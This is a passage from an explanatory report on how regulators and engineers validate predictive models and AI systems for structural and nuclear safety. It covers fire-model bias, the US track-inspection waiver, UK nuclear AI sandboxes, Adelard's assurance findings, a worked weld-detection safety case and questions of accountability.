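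Two numbers describe each kind of result. The bias is the factor by which the model predicts too high or too low on average, so a bias of 1.1 means predictions average 10% too high. The spread is the relative standard deviation of the predictions after removing the bias. Part of the scatter comes from the experiments, because instruments have errors and nobody knows a fire's heat output exactly, so analysts estimate that part and remove it. If predictions scatter around the measurements by 25% and the experiments account for 15%, the model's own spread is √(0.25² − 0.15²) = 20%.

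An engineer can then turn a prediction into a probability. For a prediction M from a model with bias δ and spread σ, the engineer assumes that the true value follows a normal distribution with mean M/δ and standard deviation σM/δ. Suppose a model predicts that the gas around a cable will heat up by 330°C, and the cable would fail at a rise of 400°C. With a bias of 1.1 and a spread of 0.20, the best estimate is a rise of 300°C with a standard deviation of 60°C, and the chance of exceeding 400°C is about 5%. If the same model had a bias of 0.8, the best estimate would be about 412°C, and the cable would more likely fail than survive even though the predicted rise is below 400°C.

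These figures apply only to fires and rooms like those in the experiments, and to particular versions of the programs. NRC and EPRI offer them only as guidance for validating later versions. The comparison is open rather than blind, so it tests the program more than the user's choice of inputs, which caused most of the disagreement at Dalmarnock.

Evaluators could calculate the bias and spread of an AI system's predictions of beam failure loads, provided the system had not seen the test results. Stating an AI system's limits of use would be harder. An engineer can list the conditions that determine whether a fire model is valid, such as fire size and ceiling height, but nobody can yet list the features of an inspection file that would make a language model misread it.

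### Fewer track inspections by eye

American railways must inspect their busier tracks by eye twice a week. Machines mounted on rail vehicles can also measure track geometry, such as the distance between the rails, and some do so without a crew. In April 2025 the Association of American Railroads, a trade group, asked to replace most visual inspections with monthly machine measurements. The Federal Railroad Administration (2025), which regulates rail safety, described the request and answered it in a decision letter that December.

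| | Railways' request | Regulator's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Inspectors must pass over each main track | Once a month | Every two weeks, as before |
| Geometry measured by machine | Monthly | At least monthly |
| Time to act on an ordinary geometry defect | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| Time to act on a serious geometry defect | 48 hours | At once |

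A serious defect here is a "multiclass drop", which puts the track more than one speed class below its rating. The time limits start once a qualified person has reviewed the machine's data.

The railways' evidence came from test programmes that began in 2018 and combined machine measurements with different amounts of visual inspection. The railways pointed to a fall in geometry defects. The regulator analysed the data in 2023 and concluded more cautiously that the programmes had shown "potential safety benefits". The five programmes had used different inspection schedules, and several railways had never gone below the legal minimum of visual inspections, so their results can't show what happens when inspectors come less often. A working group met 11 times to review the programmes and failed to agree on a recommendation.

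Labour unions and several elected officials opposed the request. They argued that machines can't identify every kind of track defect, and current track inspectors described how much experience matters at switches. This is a strong objection to using the defect counts as evidence, because a fall in geometry defects shows that the geometry has improved, but a loose bolt at a switch may never appear in the count.

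The regulator allowed a smaller change, with conditions. On each group of lines, the machines must detect no more than 2 geometry defects and 0.1 serious ones per 100 miles tested. For a group with 1,000 miles of track, that is 20 defects and one serious defect per test. A railway that exceeds either limit must return to the old inspection schedule until the rate falls. Railways must also check every defect on site, report every derailment on these lines within 24 hours, and keep the same lines in the programme for a year at a time so that the data stay comparable.

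The defect limit is a proxy outcome, and a machine that misses defects makes the track look better than it is. The letter provides some protection against this by requiring that the equipment meet a technical standard, that railways record whether it was working during each run, and that their monthly reports state whether a machine or a person found each defect. If inspectors keep finding geometry defects that the machine should have caught, the reports will show it. The programme is weaker as an experiment because railways choose which lines to enter, and their annual reports compare the state of the track with its state just before the programme began, so other changes in maintenance or traffic could account for a difference.

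The Long Island Rail Road has had a similar waiver since the 1970s, which allows one visual inspection a week with a geometry car every three months. The regulator refused requests from larger railways, turning down Norfolk Southern in 2022 and BNSF and Union Pacific under its previous administrator, according to FreightWaves' *Feds OK automation, say railroads can make fewer visual track safety checks*. The new waiver came under a different administration, so the change may reflect policy as well as data.

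The waiver lasts five years, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces New Temporary Waiver Program* (2025). Union Pacific and BNSF began using it in spring 2026, CSX in July and Norfolk Southern in August, as the advocacy group Aii reports in *Automated Track Inspection Goes National*. With all four railroads taking part, the regulator should eventually have far better data than it got from the test programmes. But these machines measure track, so the data will be of little use for evaluating a system that gives opinions on whether a structure is safe.

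### Two British trials in the nuclear industry

British nuclear law mostly sets goals and lets operators decide how to meet them. An operator writes a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The safety case must show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. These rules allow for AI but don't specify what evidence would be enough. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the Environment Agency have therefore held two "regulatory sandboxes", workshops in which regulators and operators discuss a realistic use of AI before anyone applies for permission.

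ONR and Environment Agency's *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)* describes the first trial, in 2023. One of the trial's two subjects was structural integrity. An AI system would help operators find defects in plant components before the components failed. Human inspectors had about a 90% probability of detecting such defects. The system might recommend places to inspect or, in a stronger role, decide that some places needed no inspection.

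Adelard, a safety consultancy, drafted a mock safety case for the workshops. Its main claim was that the system is acceptably safe, and three further claims had to support it:

- The requirements for the system are sufficiently defined.
- The system meets them at the start.
- The system will continue to meet them in the future.

The participants concluded that no numerical claim about the AI component's reliability was possible at the time, and that users should assume the component fails where a failure would have serious consequences. Suppose an inspector misses one defect in ten, and an AI system that checks the same parts also misses one in ten. If their misses were independent, they would both miss only one defect in 100. Under the participants' rule, the safety case can still claim only the inspector's miss rate of one in ten, even if the AI system finds extra defects in practice.

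ONR and Environment Agency report that ONR thought it difficult to use machine learning as a primary argument in the safety case for the components most important to safety, though it might reveal how cautious the existing safety margins are. For less important components, an AI analysis of plant data might support the safety case more directly. The participants recommended starting with AI in an advisory role on systems that don't affect safety. They also expected that operators might one day have to justify overruling an AI system, which would make it harder for an engineer to act on doubts about its advice.

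The second trial ran from September 2025 to March 2026 and covered models that read images. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes two uses. In the first, a model would do the initial check of weld radiographs, which are X-ray-like images that show pores and other flaws inside the metal. A radiographer would review every film with a defect that needs action, but only a sample of the films the model had cleared. In the second, models would help characterise nuclear waste. One would pick out particular items for sorting, and another would judge from video how runny a sludge is.

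ONR found no fundamental reason why these uses would be incompatible with existing rules. This finding is modest because the participants had limited information, the project aimed to speed up the use of AI, and in some of the uses other steps in the work would partly make up for the model's failures. The report carries a disclaimer that it is not a formal regulatory position. An independent team will assess any operator's application to use one of these systems.

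The discussions also showed that evidence on weld defects is likely to be scarce. Manufacturers make nuclear welds to a high standard, so a model would have few real defects to learn from. Operators may need images from other industries or artificial ones, and would have to show that these are good substitutes. ONR also found that a narrow model can be easier to validate than a generative one. A radiographer can check the film to see whether a narrow model was right about a defect, while a generative model may have many uses, each of which needs its own check.

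The waste-sorting case shows why the whole process matters. The existing manual process puts no items in the wrong category, while the model detects about 80% of the items it should. A gamma detector, which uses no AI, then measures the radioactivity of the items the model picks out. This would catch a harmless item picked by mistake. But an item the model missed might never reach the detector, so the operator would need another safeguard for missed items.

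Regulators are also comparing approaches internationally. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency has organised a similar exercise, RegLab, with AI as a subject. In 2024, ONR and the US and Canadian nuclear regulators wrote a set of principles for AI. They sort uses of AI by how independently the system acts and how serious its failure would be. They also warn that people may stop checking a system that usually works well, in which case they are no longer an effective backup.

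### Why the AI component gets little credit

British regulators expect two kinds of support for a computer-based safety system. The developer must show good practice at every stage of production, and someone independent must examine the finished system thoroughly. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which ONR commissioned from Adelard, argues that AI weakens both kinds of support.

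Good practice in conventional software starts from a complete specification, and engineers can trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it. Nobody can write such a specification for a task like recognising a dangerous crack in a photograph; if they could, an ordinary program could probably do the job. Training data take the place of the specification, and no part of the trained model corresponds to a particular requirement. Fixing one error means retraining the model, which may change its answer to any input, so developers have to test everything again.

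Independent testing has a different problem, which is that a trained model may fail on an input that looks ordinary. A conventional program that rates a beam correctly with 9 mm and with 12 mm of steel left will usually be right at 10 mm too, and an engineer can read the code to confirm it. To get the same assurance about a trained model, testers would have to try nearly every possible input, which is impossible with photographs or inspection files. Adelard also advises against relying on a model's own confidence values during operation, since there is little evidence that they match the probability of a correct answer.

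Adelard concludes that an AI component can't currently reach the reliability that engineers can demonstrate for conventional software. Summarising this research, ONR reports that no one has yet found a suitable way to assure that AI is safe and secure where failure would have significant consequences. This is consistent with the result of the second trial, because the rules allow an operator to propose AI even though nobody knows how to show that the AI component alone is reliable enough for the most serious uses.

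The proposed answer is to make the rest of the system safe even when the AI is wrong. Engineers can restrict what the AI is able to do, have conventional software check its output, or require a person to approve it. ONR sees early signs that such designs may be enough in some applications. Whether they work depends largely on whether anyone can notice the AI's errors. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) rates the risk of using AI accordingly:

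| | No effect on safety functions | Minor effect | Significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are detectable | Low | Low | Medium |
| Failures are undetectable | Low | Medium | High |

The table leaves out how often the AI fails, because that may be too hard to estimate. Structural advice can easily belong in the bottom right corner. A mistaken recommendation to keep a beam in service may read exactly like a correct one, and the beam may stand for years. Having an engineer make the final decision doesn't remove the risk. Adelard generally rates advisory systems as lower risk than those that act on their own, but notes that bad advice could still mislead the people who run a plant.

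Human approval is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because a supervisor has to recognise that something is wrong and have enough time to act. Adelard warns that organisations sometimes put a person in the process mainly to take the blame, and then expect them to catch errors that are hard to see. An engineer who receives 50 well-written assessments a day, nearly all of them correct, is in roughly this position.

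A safeguard works best if it relies on information the AI didn't use. Requiring someone to measure the asphalt and the remaining steel on site before a weak bridge stays open would probably have exposed the wrong asphalt thickness figure for Fern Hollow. It would also protect an owner if an AI system misread the bridge's file.

Adelard recommends introducing AI in stages, starting with uses that pose little risk to safety. Its examples include predicting maintenance needs and chat-style assistants for system designers, as long as people check any output that could affect safety later. Adelard puts justifying general AI tools in the last of its three phases, three to ten years away, and considers the nuclear industry still early in the first phase.

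### A safety case for one claim

A safety case for a machine-learning component is easier to follow with a single claim. Participants in the second British trial studied AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a University of York method for building the argument in six stages. Each stage produces evidence that a reviewer can challenge.

Take the claim that a model flags at least 90% of the welds at one plant in which the metal has not fused properly. The target in the British trial was similar: a 90% probability of detecting defects that need action, shown with 95% confidence. An operator might build the case like this:

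1. **Scope.** The operator starts from the hazard, a radioactive leak through a bad weld, and works out how the model could contribute to it. Since a radiographer looks at every flagged film, the main danger is a bad weld among the films the model clears.
2. **Requirements.** The operator turns this into something measurable. The model must reach the 90% target, and must do so for all the weld thicknesses and film exposures used at the plant.
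3. **Data.** The developer shows that the images are relevant to the plant, cover the conditions in the requirements, have correct labels and include enough of each kind of defect. The label is more convincing if someone cut the weld open than if one radiographer gave an opinion.
4. **Training.** The developer explains the choice of model and settings, and shows that the model performs well on images kept aside during development.
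5. **Verification.** People who did not develop the model test it on images that the developers have never seen.
6. **Deployment.** The operator checks that the model works with the plant's own scanners and staff, monitors its errors, and decides in advance which changes will require a new test.

A shortage of defects makes the fifth stage difficult. To have 95% confidence that the model detects at least 90% of defects, the operator needs to test it on 29 defects if it finds them all, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. If it misses one, the operator needs 46. Even a model that detects 95% of defects in the long run has only a 23% chance of finding all 29. Making the same claim separately for three kinds of defect takes at least 87 real examples that were not used for training.

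The test also needs welds without defects, to show how often the model raises false alarms. In the British trial, the developers trained and tested their models only on images of defects. Too many false alarms would remove the benefit of using the model and could make radiographers less careful with the films it flags.

Reviewing a small sample of cleared films would not be a strong safeguard either. Suppose 100 of 10,000 films show a dangerous defect, and the model flags 90 of them along with 5% of the rest. It clears about 9,400 films, ten of which show a dangerous defect. If the radiographer reviews 300 of the cleared films at random, the chance of seeing any of those ten is only about 28%. The operator can use the sample to detect that a model has become much worse, but can't count on it to find individual bad welds.

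This kind of case is much harder to make for a language model that answers any question about a structure. The first stage has no clear boundary, because the engineer may ask about anything. The third stage is often impossible, because the owner can't inspect the training data. Adelard notes that many models from outside suppliers come without a clear record of their data or code, but accepts that using them may be reasonable where the hazards are lower.

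An owner could still make a narrow claim about a general model, such as that it misreads the remaining steel thickness on fewer than 1% of the owner's standard inspection forms. By the rule of three, this claim would be supported if the model read 300 randomly chosen forms without an error, as long as the model and the forms stay the same. The owner would still need other evidence for the recommendation to leave the beam in service.

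### Who remains responsible

Regulators also want to know who is accountable for a decision. In British nuclear plants, the operator stays legally accountable even if a supplier built the AI system. ONR expects operators to be "intelligent customers", with enough knowledge of their own to judge what they are buying. This may be difficult because the operator needs to know about the training data for the safety case, but the supplier may treat the data as a trade secret.

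The rules for ordinary buildings in England also place duties on people and organisations. Since October 2023, the building regulations have required anyone who does design work to have the necessary skills, knowledge, experience and behaviours. For fire safety in most buildings other than private homes, a "responsible person", often the employer or the owner, must make sure the risks are given a suitable and sufficient assessment and record who carried it out. An engineer or assessor may use AI to help with this work, but can't pass the duty to the software.

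Rules that require a competent person to sign safety advice establish who is accountable after a failure, but they don't show that the advice was good. A competent assessor who signs an AI-written fire assessment without visiting the building may miss the same locked exit as the AI. The signature would be useful evidence only if the assessor recorded which facts they had checked and how.

The European Union's AI Act places duties on an AI system's provider as well as its user. It treats a system as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in managing road traffic or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers of such systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest.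 A system that gives advice on a single beam would not always count as high-risk, because the Act classifies systems by their intended purpose. A program that monitors pressure in a water network to prevent accidents is a clearer case than a chatbot that an engineer happens to consult about a bridge.

None of the regulatory decisions or trials described here accepted general AI advice as the only evidence that a structure was safe. The American rail regulator kept weekly visual inspections and requires people to confirm what the machines find. The British trials did not approve any system for use. Fire models are closest to acceptance, after 340 experiments, but a plant's engineers still have to show that the fire they are worried about resembles those tested.
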